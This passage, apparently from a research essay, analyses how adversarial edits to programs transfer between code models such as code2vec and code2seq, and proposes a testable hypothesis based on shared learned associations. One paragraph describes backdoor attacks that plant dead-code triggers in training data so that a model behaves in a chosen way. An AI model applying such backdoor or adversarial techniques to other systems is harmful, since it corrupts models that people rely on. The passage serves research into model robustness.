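CodeTAE did much worse in the later tests in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, averaging about 11%, which was lower than random insertions. Different tasks and edit limits may explain part of the gap, but the earlier 30% to 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often random edits would have fooled the same victim models.

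That study also measured the cosine similarity between different models' internal vectors for the same programs. The average was 0.051 for one pair of designs and at most 0.002 for the others. These low values don't show that the models have little in common, because the numbers in one model's vectors don't correspond to those in another's. The distances in that study have the same flaw. Checking whether two models agree about which programs are close to each other would be more informative.

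Yang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model on CodeTAE's adversarial programs improved its accuracy on ordinary code as well as its robustness. This supports the idea that code models share features, because programs that merely exploited one encoder's quirks would be less likely to help. But extra varied training data often improves a model regardless of where the data comes from.

### Shared meaning or accident

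Together, these explanations suggest the hypothesis that a targeted attack transfers when its edit relies on an association both models have learned, rather than on a peculiarity of the surrogate. A shared association would make the gradients of the target answer's score point in similar directions in the two models.

In three successful cases, a person could tell from the edit what the target was, which nobody could do with `scsqbhj`. When Quiring and colleagues imitated a programmer's style, 79% of the impersonations that fooled the substitute also fooled the victim. In code search, transfer to the larger model depended more on closeness to the query's words than on the surrogate's gradients. STRATA writes the target word into the program.

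Backdoor attacks are a loose parallel. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that a certain pattern, the trigger, later makes the model behave in a chosen way. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* reports that fixed pieces of dead code work well as triggers across models and datasets, while triggers adapted to their context transfer poorly between datasets. However, a backdoored model learns its trigger from planted examples, so this is weak evidence about the associations models learn without them.

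A word's effect on transfer depends only on what the models have learned about it, which can differ from what it means to a programmer. For example, naming variables after the target had little effect on code2vec but worked much better on code2seq. The reason may be that code2vec chooses among complete function names, whereas code2seq builds a name out of words.

Gradients and meaning are also hard to separate in practice. Wang and colleagues found that in 83% of cases, their full method's top-ranked token was also in the top 20 by gradient alone. On that task, ranking by gradient often favors words related to the query. Removing one part of the attack therefore doesn't cleanly remove either the meaning that models share or the quirks specific to the surrogate.

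The hypothesis predicts much less about untargeted attacks, which can succeed without any shared association with a wrong answer.

If we call an association shared whenever an attack transfers, the hypothesis is circular and can't fail. To test it properly, researchers would have to classify the names beforehand, for instance by how often they occur and how strongly they are associated with the target in the training corpus. They would then craft targeted attacks on one model with each group of names, and try the successful ones on a second copy trained from a different random start and on a model of another design. Random names would serve as a control. Frequent names with strong associations should often produce the target on all the models. Rare names without such associations should produce it about as often as expected by chance, even where they cause many other errors.
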